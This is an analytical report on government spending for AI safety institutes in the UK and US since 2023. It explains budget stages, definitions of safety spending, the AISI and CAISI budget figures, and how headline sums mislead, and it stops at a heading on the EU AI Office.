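# Public money for AI safety since 2023, compared with philanthropy and with investment in AI

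## What counts as public money for AI safety

Public money for AI safety is what governments spend to find out how artificial intelligence could cause harm and to prevent that harm. Some of it goes to universities as research grants. The most visible part goes to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The first institute opened in November 2023, so the budget record is short, and many of its figures are easy to misread.

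### The surge of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the first such institute. Officials worried that AI could spread disinformation, aid cyberattacks and help people make chemical weapons, and some experts feared that people could lose control of advanced systems. Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023.

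The UK moved first, announcing a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss testing models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome.

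That month the UK turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the US announced an institute of its own. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one by October 2024. Unlike the British, American and Japanese bodies, the EU AI Office had the power to regulate, since it supervises companies under the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models.

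The British and American institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is on its third name and now appears as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Ten members founded an international network of the institutes in November 2024 and renamed it a year later, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Searching budget documents for "AI safety" will therefore miss much of this funding, so what the money pays for is a better guide to whether it counts than the name of the body that receives it.

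### The stages of a public sum

A government usually announces a sum first, but the announcement provides no money. In the United States, the next figure is often a budget request, the amount the administration asks Congress to provide. Congress may then pass an authorization, a law that permits a program and sometimes names a sum for it. For programs with yearly funding, that sum is only permission, according to the Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms. The money comes from a separate law, the appropriation. An agency then takes on obligations, such as signed contracts, and finally makes payments, called outlays. Funds the agency doesn't commit within the permitted period lapse.

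Figures for a single body can differ widely, as they do for CAISSI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032. That comes to $120 million over six years. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million a year and then withdrew the proposal, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. For fiscal 2026 Congress had appropriated up to $10 million. Each of these figures is accurate if labeled correctly, but only the appropriation, at most $10 million, was money the center could use.

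In Britain, ministers set out spending plans, sometimes years ahead, and then ask Parliament for each year's money in Supply Estimates. Members of Parliament can propose to cut the amounts but not to raise them. HM Treasury's manual for officials, *Supply Estimates* (2026), explains that the resulting acts cover one financial year and that any spending authority a department has not used by the end of March lapses. The acts set limits for whole departments, and a department may move money between activities within a limit, so the vote does not guarantee any sum to an institute inside a department, such as AISI. The institute's actual spending, called outturn, is known only after the year ends. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026) compiles outturn for the whole government.

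A promise of funding over many years is even weaker. AISI's founding paper offered to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed that much. Parliament would have to vote on the money every year.

### Three boundaries

Even when the stages show that money exists, whether it counts as money for safety depends on the definition, and official definitions vary in breadth. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Almost any public work on a bad effect of software could count under that wording. The Bletchley declaration focused on the most capable models and on deliberate misuse and loss of control. Because the total depends largely on the definition, it helps to separate three categories.

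Narrow safety spending pays for testing advanced AI models and for research on their severe risks, including misuse and loss of control. Broad safety spending also covers work on reliability, standards, fairness and regulation. AI-related security spending pays for defenses, often AI-based, against cyber or biological threats that AI may worsen. Neither safety total includes it. It also differs from "AI security" as used in the UK paper, where the term meant protecting AI systems themselves from theft and attack.

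If a national cyber defense center buys AI software to spot intruders in hospital networks, the purchase is AI-related security spending, because the AI is a tool for protecting the hospitals. The center might also pay a team to measure how well a new AI model can break into networks. That team's cost is narrow safety spending, because the team is examining the model itself.

Money for a standard that checks whether hiring software treats applicants equally counts only as broad safety spending, because the harm, though real, does not depend on the most advanced models. A decade-old program can cause it. The institutes' work is harder to divide this way. AISI's founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things it would test for, alongside weapons and loss of control. Even so, Araujo and colleagues report that some critics have faulted the institutes for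 neglecting fairness and bias. Where an institute publishes a single total, it is sensible to count all of it as narrow spending, though this overstates the narrow figure a little. The £100 million for the UK taskforce calls for more caution, because the taskforce was also meant to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. The government kept both jobs in the parent department when the institute split off.

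Misclassifying supercomputers causes the largest errors because they cost so much. The founding paper promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of machines for British AI researchers that includes the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol. Researchers of every kind use these machines, so the cost of building them is general AI spending and belongs in none of the three categories. The hours that AISI's staff use count as a non-cash resource for narrow safety work, but hours they are entitled to and don't use add nothing. A stated safety aim does not change the classification either. Obernolte said a shared American computing resource would help researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but one could say that of nearly any AI research program.

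### Rules for comparison

The most common mistake is to mix periods. In 2019–20 British ministers announced a £14 billion package for schools. The figure was the sum of three years' increases over the 2019–20 level: £2.6 billion, £4.8 billion and £7.1 billion. In its *OSR statement on school funding announcements*, the Office for Statistics Regulation found the published explanation adequate but warned that people who read only the headline might take £14 billion for a yearly rise.

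AI safety budgets are easy to misread in the same way. A table in the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues lists "£100 million until 2030" for the UK institute, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one, €46.5 million in setup funding for the EU AI Office, and C$50 million for Canada with no period given. The UK institute's founding paper described the £100 million as an initial investment, with annual funding to follow, so spreading it over seven years, at about £14 million a year, leaves out the later funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) put the UK institute's yearly budget at about eight times the US center's $10 million.

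Among its main findings, Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of US public investment in AI, the total for 2013 through 2024, with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The ratio is 14 to 1, but it understates the annual gap because it sets twelve years of public money against one year of private money. With only the public money of 2024, about $5.9 billion, the ratio is nearly 49 to 1.

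The first rule is to convert every multi-year sum into an annual one. A government's published year-by-year plan, if there is one, is better than an even split, because new programs tend to start slowly. Financial years also differ between countries. The American fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025 and the British year 2025–26 began in April 2025, so the two share only six months.

Currency conversions should state the exchange rate and year used, preferably the average rate for the year in which the money was available. Otherwise a budget set in pounds can seem to grow only because the pound rose. Comparisons over longer periods should also state whether the figures are adjusted for inflation.

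Cash and in-kind resources (computing time, model access, credits or staff given instead of money) belong in separate columns. An institute cannot pay salaries with credits for a company's AI model, and the stated value of those credits is normally based on the price that customers pay.

A joint fund counts once, and each partner gets credit only for its own share. If two governments and a charity each announce the same £30 million fund, the total is still £30 million. Money can also be counted twice when a new announcement repeats an old sum. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statements about public funding* asks departments to make clear whether an increase is new money, a transfer from existing budgets or a repeat of something already announced. It also lists inconsistent comparisons as a common fault.

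### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a government announces a five-year "£100 million AI safety program". The government puts in £60 million in cash, a foundation adds £20 million in cash, and an AI company gives model credits that it values at £20 million. The government spends £10 million of its share on AI tools to defend hospital networks, £10 million on a fairness standard, and £40 million on testing advanced models and studying their severe risks. The exchange rate is $1.25 to the pound throughout.

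| What the figure includes | Five years | Per year | Per year in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the headline | £100m | £20m | $25m |
| Cash from all partners | £80m | £16m | $20m |
| Government cash | £60m | £12m | $15m |
| Government cash for broad safety | £50m | £10m | $12.5m |
| Government cash for narrow safety | £40m | £8m | $10m |

If hiring goes slowly and the testing team spends only £5 million of its £8 million in the first year, actual spending on narrow safety is a twentieth of the headline figure, even though every figure was true. If the foundation and the company also publicize the program at its full value, someone adding up the three press releases will get £300 million.

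An announcement can include money that was already announced. Suppose £10 million of the £40 million had appeared in an announcement the year before. The government would still provide £8 million a year for narrow safety, but only £6 million a year of it would be new. The £8 million figure is right for comparing this government with another, and the £6 million figure is right for judging how much the latest announcement added.

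### Which records show spending

Accounts published after the year has ended are the most direct evidence of what a body spent, but they can lack detail because a department may report an institute together with other work. Records of obligations are the next most direct, and show what an agency has committed to pay. Appropriations and the sums voted by Parliament show what was available, including money that may later lapse. Requests and authorizations show what somebody wanted or permitted. Announcements are the least direct, although they may be the only evidence for a new program.

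Procurement databases fall in different places on this scale depending on the country. The American data that Stanford HAI used record obligations. Many European entries give the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement, which buyers may never reach, and the European data leave out grants. The institute therefore presents the two separately. The totals for 2013 through 2024 are $20.4 billion for the United States and $3.7 billion for the European countries. Without grants, the American total is about $4.6 billion. Neither set covers the salaries of civil servants, which matter a great deal for a government testing team.

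Staff numbers and lists of completed tests are useful for checking financial records. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, or more than $800,000 per person. Pay for a dozen people could hardly have used up that money. The rest may have gone to contractors, computing or other NIST employees, or stayed unspent, but we cannot tell which from the headcount.

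## UK budget records

Since 2023, the UK government has announced sums of £100 million, £240 million and £120 million for AISI or its predecessor. AISI also gives a figure of £66 million a year. All four figures are plans rather than records of spending. Only the last is annual, so tracing the budget from year to year requires some assumptions.

### From the taskforce to a yearly budget

The £100 million of April 2023 was for AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce. An even split over the two financial years to March 2025 gives £50 million a year. That probably overstates spending on the early safety work, because the taskforce had to recruit a team before it could spend much, and some of the money may have gone to its work on public services.

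The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year, but does not say which year. The same page links to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI first published in 2025–26, so the figure probably describes that year or the next. AISI separately lists priority use of public supercomputers and more than £15 million for grants. The supercomputers are clearly extra, since they cost far more than £66 million. But the grants may come out of the yearly budget, so adding the £15 million to the £66 million could count the same money twice.

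The next sum came from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI received £240 million, or 12% of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program for developing and using AI. The plan also included a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research.

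Whether £240 million was an increase depends on how many years it covers. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and capital budgets for four, and British budget rules treat most research and development as capital. AISI would get £80 million a year over three years, 21% more than £66 million, or £60 million a year over four, a 9% cut even before inflation.

### The extra £120 million

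On October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Neither the announcement nor Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives the period the money covers.

The annual budget can therefore only be stated as a range. The table below spreads the £120 million over two, three or four years and adds the yearly amount to each of three possible starting budgets: the four-year reading of the Spending Review, AISI's own figure, and the three-year reading.

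| Period of the £120m | Extra per year | Added to £60m | Added to £66m | Added to £80m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60m | £120m | £126m | £140m |
| Three years | £40m | £100m | £106m | £120m |
| Four years | £30m | £90m | £96m | £110m |

Another item in the October package may indicate how long the new AISI money will last. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, while Reuters listed an extra £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the funding runs for a little over two years, which roughly fits the rest of 2026–27 plus two full years to March 2029, when the current day-to-day budgets end. On the same schedule, AISI would receive about £52 million more a year, bringing its annual total to about £118 million if £66 million is the right starting point. I would not rely heavily on this estimate,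 since the two descriptions may refer to different programs.

The policy decisions chapter of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) contains the formal list of measures. If it shows a yearly cost for AISI, that figure should replace these assumptions. The plans could also change soon, because the government intends to hold another spending review in 2027. A later review could cut AISI's basic budget while leaving the extra £120 million in place, in which case the institute would gain less than £120 million overall.

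Put in order, the figures give this rough history:

| Financial year | Annual budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | About £50m | The taskforce's £100m, split evenly |
| 2025–26 | £66m | AISI's own figure, assuming it applies to this year |
| 2026–27 | £60m–£80m, plus any early part of the £120m | Spending Review |
| 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £90m–£140m | Spending Review, plus the £120m over two to four years |

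On these assumptions, the government has planned about £526 million for AISI and the taskforce since 2023. The total covers six or seven financial years, depending on how long the Spending Review money lasts, so it averages £75 million to £88 million a year. Most of the money is for financial years that have not ended.

### Budgets and outturn

AISI's spending falls under the accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), because AISI was a directorate of DSIT in these years and did not present separate accounts to Parliament. DSIT (2026) published its annual report and accounts for 2025–26 in July 2026. In the performance overview, the department's top official gives figures for several programs, including £187 million for digital skills and £210 million for a plan to protect government systems from cyberattacks. He describes AISI's growth and its testing but not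 how much it spent. The overview therefore has no figure for actual spending to compare with the £66 million, or with the taskforce's £100 million, which belongs to earlier years.

DSIT's total spending is too large to reveal whether AISI spent its budget. The department is responsible for £58.5 billion of public research and development spending from 2026–27 through 2029–30, or about £14.6 billion a year. AISI's £66 million is less than half a percent of that yearly amount. If the institute left half its budget unspent, the difference would be undetectable among much larger changes elsewhere.

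Reorganizations make it even harder to compare one year with the next. DSIT took in a cyber directorate from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, the body responsible for broadband in November, and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. That month it also replaced its Artificial Intelligence group with one for emerging technology and AI. Any of these changes could cause a jump in the department's or the group's spending.

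More departmental changes seem to have followed. On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and a digital and culture department. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a speech by the AI minister, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). If AISI has moved out of DSIT, its spending for 2026–27 may appear in another department's accounts.

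Some public work on AI risks may be funded outside AISI's budget. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) raises the budget of the intelligence agencies by £600 million in real terms over the review period. The agencies do not publish what they spend on individual programs, so nobody outside government can tell how much of the increase pays for studying AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, will also receive money to expand in Manchester, but Reuters reports that the sum is unspecified. The British government therefore plans to spend at least AISI's budget on narrow safety work, and possibly more.

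### Staff and pay

Staffing data are also limited. DSIT reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to more than 100 technical staff, and AISI's website gives the same number. Both figures are minimums, so they do not show whether the team is still growing. AISI gives no number for its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total headcount is unknown.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from the companies whose models it tests. It says its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ. AISI describes itself as a startup within government, but does not say on the same page what it pays or whether its staff are exempt from normal civil service pay limits. DSIT mentions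 a new function for bringing leading AI specialists into government, but does not give the terms either.

As with the American institute, the budget per head is a poor guide to pay. Divided among 100 technical staff, £66 million comes to £660,000 each. Even if each cost £300,000 a year, including pension and employer's taxes, more than half the budget would be left for other things.

Pay could limit how quickly AISI can use the new money. If it cannot match salaries at AI companies, it may take years to fill its new posts, even with the budget for them. Its annual budget could then nearly double while the amount of testing rose much more slowly. Figures for actual spending (outturn) and regular staff counts would show whether this was happening.

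### The October 2026 package

AISI's £120 million was part of a package that Reuters put at around £600 million ($800 million). The items Reuters listed add up to £621 million. Four security items make up £415 million of that total: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. The other £206 million includes investment in British companies, research and procurement contracts, a chip design academy, and money for regional mayors.

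By Budget day the total had grown to more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026*, a report for the newspaper City AM (Koopman, 2026). The new items included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. Adding these to Reuters' list gives £685 million, so at least £15 million of the £700 million is for items on neither list. The £700 million includes most or all of the earlier £600 million.

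Of the four security items, only AISI's £120 million is narrow safety spending. The other three, which total £295 million, are AI-related security spending. Some of AISI's money will pay for technical standards, which would count as broad safety spending if the government published the amount separately.

The government will spend the biosecurity money on a new AI Biosecurity Lab (£100 million) and on disease surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens (£65 million). According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work could protect people from a pathogen designed with an AI model, but would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. The lab's initial work does not include testing whether AI models can help someone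 make a weapon.

The two cyber projects also use AI mainly as a tool. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, to improve the country's defenses. HM Treasury set aside £25 million of the Shield's £60 million for a challenge fund to support British AI and cyber security innovators, so the project is partly industrial policy. The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

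The National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. Koopman reports that it will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Developing ways to detect a loss of control could count as narrow safety research, but responding to incidents is closer to ordinary cyber defense. Without a split of the unit's £40 million between the two, it is reasonable to give the narrow total both with and without that money.

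The "safety" total therefore changes a great deal with the definition:

| Definition | Items included | Total | Share of the listed £685m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety, strictly defined | AISI | £120m | 18% |
| Narrow safety, including the new unit | AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit | £160m | 23% |
| The original security package | AISI, biosecurity and the two cyber projects | £415m | 61% |
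| All listed security items | The original package, the new unit and public-service cyber security | £479m | 70% |
| All harms from AI, including economic ones | All listed security items and research on AI's economic impact | £502m | 73% |

The last row uses the government's 2023 definition of AI safety, which included economic harms. Its figure is about four times the one in the first row, although both describe the same package. Broad safety spending has no separate row because none of the items outside AISI is clearly for reliability, fairness or standards. Based on the published detail, the broad and narrow totals are the same.

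£120 million or £160 million is the right figure to compare with the spending of a charity that funds research on controlling advanced AI. The £415 million is what the government has promised for defenses against threats that AI may worsen. It is not an annual figure, because the government has not given a period for each item. If AISI's share covers two to four years, the strictly defined narrow spending in the package is £30 million to £60 million a year.

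The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100 million of public money is counted in the £165 million for biosecurity, the £415 million for security and the two package totals. It is also counted in the "up to £300mn" in the Cabinet Office announcement, so that figure overlaps with the £165 million. The rest of the "up to £300mn" is company commitments, largely model credits.

The lab will also need separate treatment in future accounts because it will be an independent non-profit and the government wants philanthropists to help pay for it. A department's accounts may show a grant to the lab in one year while the lab spends the money in the next, and the lab's spending may include private donations.

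## US budget records

The US center, CAISI, has had a budget of about $10 million a year for most of its existence. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double this budget, but no such increase had become law by late November. Most of the larger figures cited are for its parent agency, NIST, or come from bills that would not provide any money.

### From the founding to fiscal 2026

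The US government announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, a month into fiscal 2024. The $10 million that Araujo and colleagues listed for 2024/2025 could cover one fiscal year or two. There is no new congressional figure for the center for fiscal 2025. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* notes that Congress passed a stopgap law for that whole year instead of a detailed spending bill. Such a law, called a continuing resolution, keeps agencies funded at a set level, often the previous year's, and normally gives no detailed instructions, which would explain the missing figure.

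The fiscal 2026 law is more specific. President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, a blog that tracks spending bills. In the statement explaining the law, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand the work through the center.

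The first phrase sets a minimum, so NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI. The second sets a maximum, so NIST could spend $4 million on the center and still comply. People who repeat the second figure tend to drop the "up to", which makes the maximum look like the amount budgeted.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by the head of NIST's budget office and its policy director, puts the center's existing budget slightly higher, at $11.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* uses the same base. Neither document explains the extra $1 million, but there are two plausible explanations.

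NIST assigned $56.0 million to AI in fiscal 2026, $1 million above the minimum, and may have given the extra million to the center. The difference could instead come from an inflation adjustment. NIST added $947,000 to the AI budget for rising costs to get its starting point for fiscal 2027. If all of that went to the center, $10 million would become $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the $16.053 million increase that NIST requested then gives exactly $27 million, the total in the submission. However, the $947,000 was for all of NIST's AI work, and the center's proportional share would be only about $170,000.

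The spending plan that NIST had to send Congress would be better evidence. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had 45 days after the law took effect to submit one, so NIST's was due in early March. A timeline in the June slides lists the plan as under review within the executive branch. Until the plan or an account of actual spending is available, "up to $10 million" is the best description of what Congress provided, and $11 million is NIST's baseline.

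NIST has also been slow to use its AI money. In fiscal 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million, or 75%, compared with 98% of the year's appropriation for its research account as a whole. NIST had filled its AI positions to about the same extent as its positions in quantum science and biotechnology, where it committed nearly all the money, so vacancies do not seem to be the reason. The leftover funds did not lapse, and NIST planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in fiscal 2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation. The submission has no separate figure for the center's commitments, so the center may have committed its full share while other AI programs left money uncommitted.

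### NIST's misleading total

In its summary of the fiscal 2026 appropriations law, the Senate Appropriations Committee put NIST's total at $1.847 billion and said that $1.25 billion of this would support research in AI and other fields. The online article *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* reported a rise of nearly $700 million and described it as support for AI, cybersecurity and quantum research.

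The table that Gates and Szakal published allows a breakdown of that rise:

| Part of NIST's budget ($ millions) | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Local projects in the research account | 0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| Local construction projects | 0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
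| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | +690.1 |

Local projects account for $663.2 million, or 96%, of the increase. Members of Congress choose the recipients, which must be non-profit bodies whose projects fit the agency's mission. The money passes through NIST's accounts, but NIST's laboratories cannot use it. Fiscal 2025 had no such projects because Congress passed only the stopgap law.

The center's money comes from the laboratory programs, whose budget fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6%. Congress rejected the administration's proposed cut of $150 million to research and standards. Within the smaller laboratory budget, AI funding rose by 10%, from $51.0 million to $56.0 million, while NIST's total budget grew by 60%. AI positions increased from 81 to 93, while positions across the research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450. The center could receive up to $10 million, the same figure Araujo and colleagues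 had given in 2024.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut NIST's total by 54%, to $853.9 million, but two-thirds of the drop comes from the end of the local projects. Without them, the cut is 28%, which is still severe. The only program increase in NIST's request is the expansion of the center.

### The request for fiscal 2027

NIST asked for $73.0 million for AI, $17.0 million more than in fiscal 2026. Gates and Szakal say this increase would raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, but the center's new total in the submission to Congress is $27 million.

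*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, helps reconcile the two figures. Of the $17.0 million, $16.053 million is for the center and $947,000 is the inflation adjustment. The slides credit both amounts to the center, while the submission counts only the first. The lower figure is better to use because the adjustment covers all of NIST's AI work.

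NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. This is separate from the center's existing $11 million. The other $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

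NIST wants the center to work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and testing models for these is narrow safety spending. It also wants the center to analyze advanced Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. That work can reveal dangers, but it can also serve as market intelligence, and NIST justifies the increase mainly by the need to spread American AI abroad and outdo foreign competitors. The $5 million is harder to classify, because testing whether a model respects free speech has little to do with severe risks. The submission doesn't break the money down further, so the whole increase can count as narrow safety spending only with the caveat that some of it may fund other work.

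The submission is unusually detailed about how the money would be spent. NIST wants 34 new positions, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. It expects hiring delays to reduce the first year's staffing to the equivalent of 25 full-time employees. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, a little under a third of the increase. The largest other items are research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

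The highest salary on the list is $169,279, so the center, like AISI, may struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. If the center cannot fill the jobs, NIST could again end the year with uncommitted AI money.

NIST also set a target for published reports on the testing of frontier models:

| Fiscal year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
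| 2028 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The $16 million works out to $4 million per additional report in the first year and about $2.3 million from the third year, if the increase continues. This is a crude measure of value for money, since some of the center's work may never appear in a public report. The measure also became harder to apply during 2026, when the center stopped publishing its findings.

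### The spending bills in Congress

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 and sent it to the full House two days later as H.R. 8845. The bill would give NIST $1,299.8 million, far more than the administration requested. Much of the difference is $274.6 million for local projects and $175 million for a program the administration wanted to end, which helps small manufacturers.

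The House amount for NIST's laboratories is $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration's figure of $729.2 million. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee say it is $119 million below fiscal 2026. If it became law, NIST would have to cut other laboratory work to expand the center, and the cuts might need to be slightly larger than it had proposed.

The Senate is further behind, as its Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its bill until November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is marked as a draft in preparation for a committee session. The bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which mentions AI as one of several fields the money would support.

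Neither total indicates how much the center would receive. Its $10 million limit for fiscal 2026 was in the statement accompanying the law, so any fiscal 2027 figure would probably be in the House committee's report or the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That figure would be one chamber's proposal until both chambers agree on a final text.

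Congress had not enacted a full-year appropriation by November 19, when Irene Ngun wrote in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that funding levels were still unsettled and that the current stopgap law would expire on December 11. Another stopgap could keep the center near its old budget for longer. The center therefore could not count on any money from the proposed expansion in the first part of fiscal 2027.

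### Bills that authorize but do not fund

Members of Congress have also proposed writing the center into law. It now exists by decision of the executive branch, and a law would make it harder for a future administration to close or redirect the center. Its funding would still depend on yearly spending bills.

The House Science Committee's June bill includes $20 million a year for the center, $7 million less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027. That gap helps explain why the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but wanted to settle it later. The committee still approved the bill unanimously.

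The bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too, because he did not yet know the right number. The limit could matter as much as the budget for a testing body, since the center might have money for specialists it was not allowed to hire.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would give the center a legal basis and set safety rules for frontier models. It would also override many state AI laws, so the center's provisions could lose the near-universal support they had in the Science Committee. In June it was still a discussion draft without a bill number.

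In February, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced S. 3952, a bill on AI standards (Young, Cantwell and colleagues, *To establish artificial intelligence standards*, 2026). It appears to be the latest version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which can authorize programs but does not write the spending bills.

### Calls for a larger budget

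In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations also asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center (ARI, 2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software industry association. They argued that better measurement would build public trust in AI and keep the United States ahead, but they did not request a specific amount.

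By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, which does not mention an amount. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because the center evaluates leading developers' models. A better-equipped center could find more faults in OpenAI's models, but it could also give the company a credible outside test to cite.

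The money has not arrived more because of the delay in the ordinary spending bills and the House's decision to give the laboratories less than the administration requested than because of opposition to the center, since the administration, Obernolte, Babin, OpenAI and the 26 organizations all favor a larger budget. Supporters also disagree widely on how much is enough, with proposals ranging from the $20 million in the House bill to the $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment.

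### Staff, leadership and the White House

There is no reliable current headcount for the center. NIST's 93 AI positions in fiscal 2026 cover all its AI work, and Araujo and colleagues' count of about a dozen staff dates from 2024. Based on the budget request, each new full-time employee would cost about $203,000 in pay and benefits. As a rough estimate, the center can afford about 17 people if it spends the same share of its existing $11 million on staff as NIST planned for the increase. The real number could be higher if other parts of NIST lend employees, or lower because of the departures that ABC News reports.

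The government hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was acting director while also running NIST, which has more than 2,000 employees. The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, as head of NIST on May 18.

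The center also has a new name, which includes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's budget submission and June slides still use the previous name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The House Science Committee's bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which also has the initials CAISI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Under such an arrangement the appropriation still goes to NIST, so the published figures can show how much money the center has, but not whether it reports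 informally to the White House or who decides what it tests.

The Associated Press's UK-to-US ratio of about eight to one depends on which US figure is used. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October, which is nearly nine times the $10 million limit and eight times NIST's $11 million. Even the requested $27 million would be less than a third of AISI's current budget. The comparison leaves out about $45 million of other AI work at NIST, some of which, such as standards for reliability, would count as broad safety spending.

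## Budgets and staff of the EU AI Office and other national institutes

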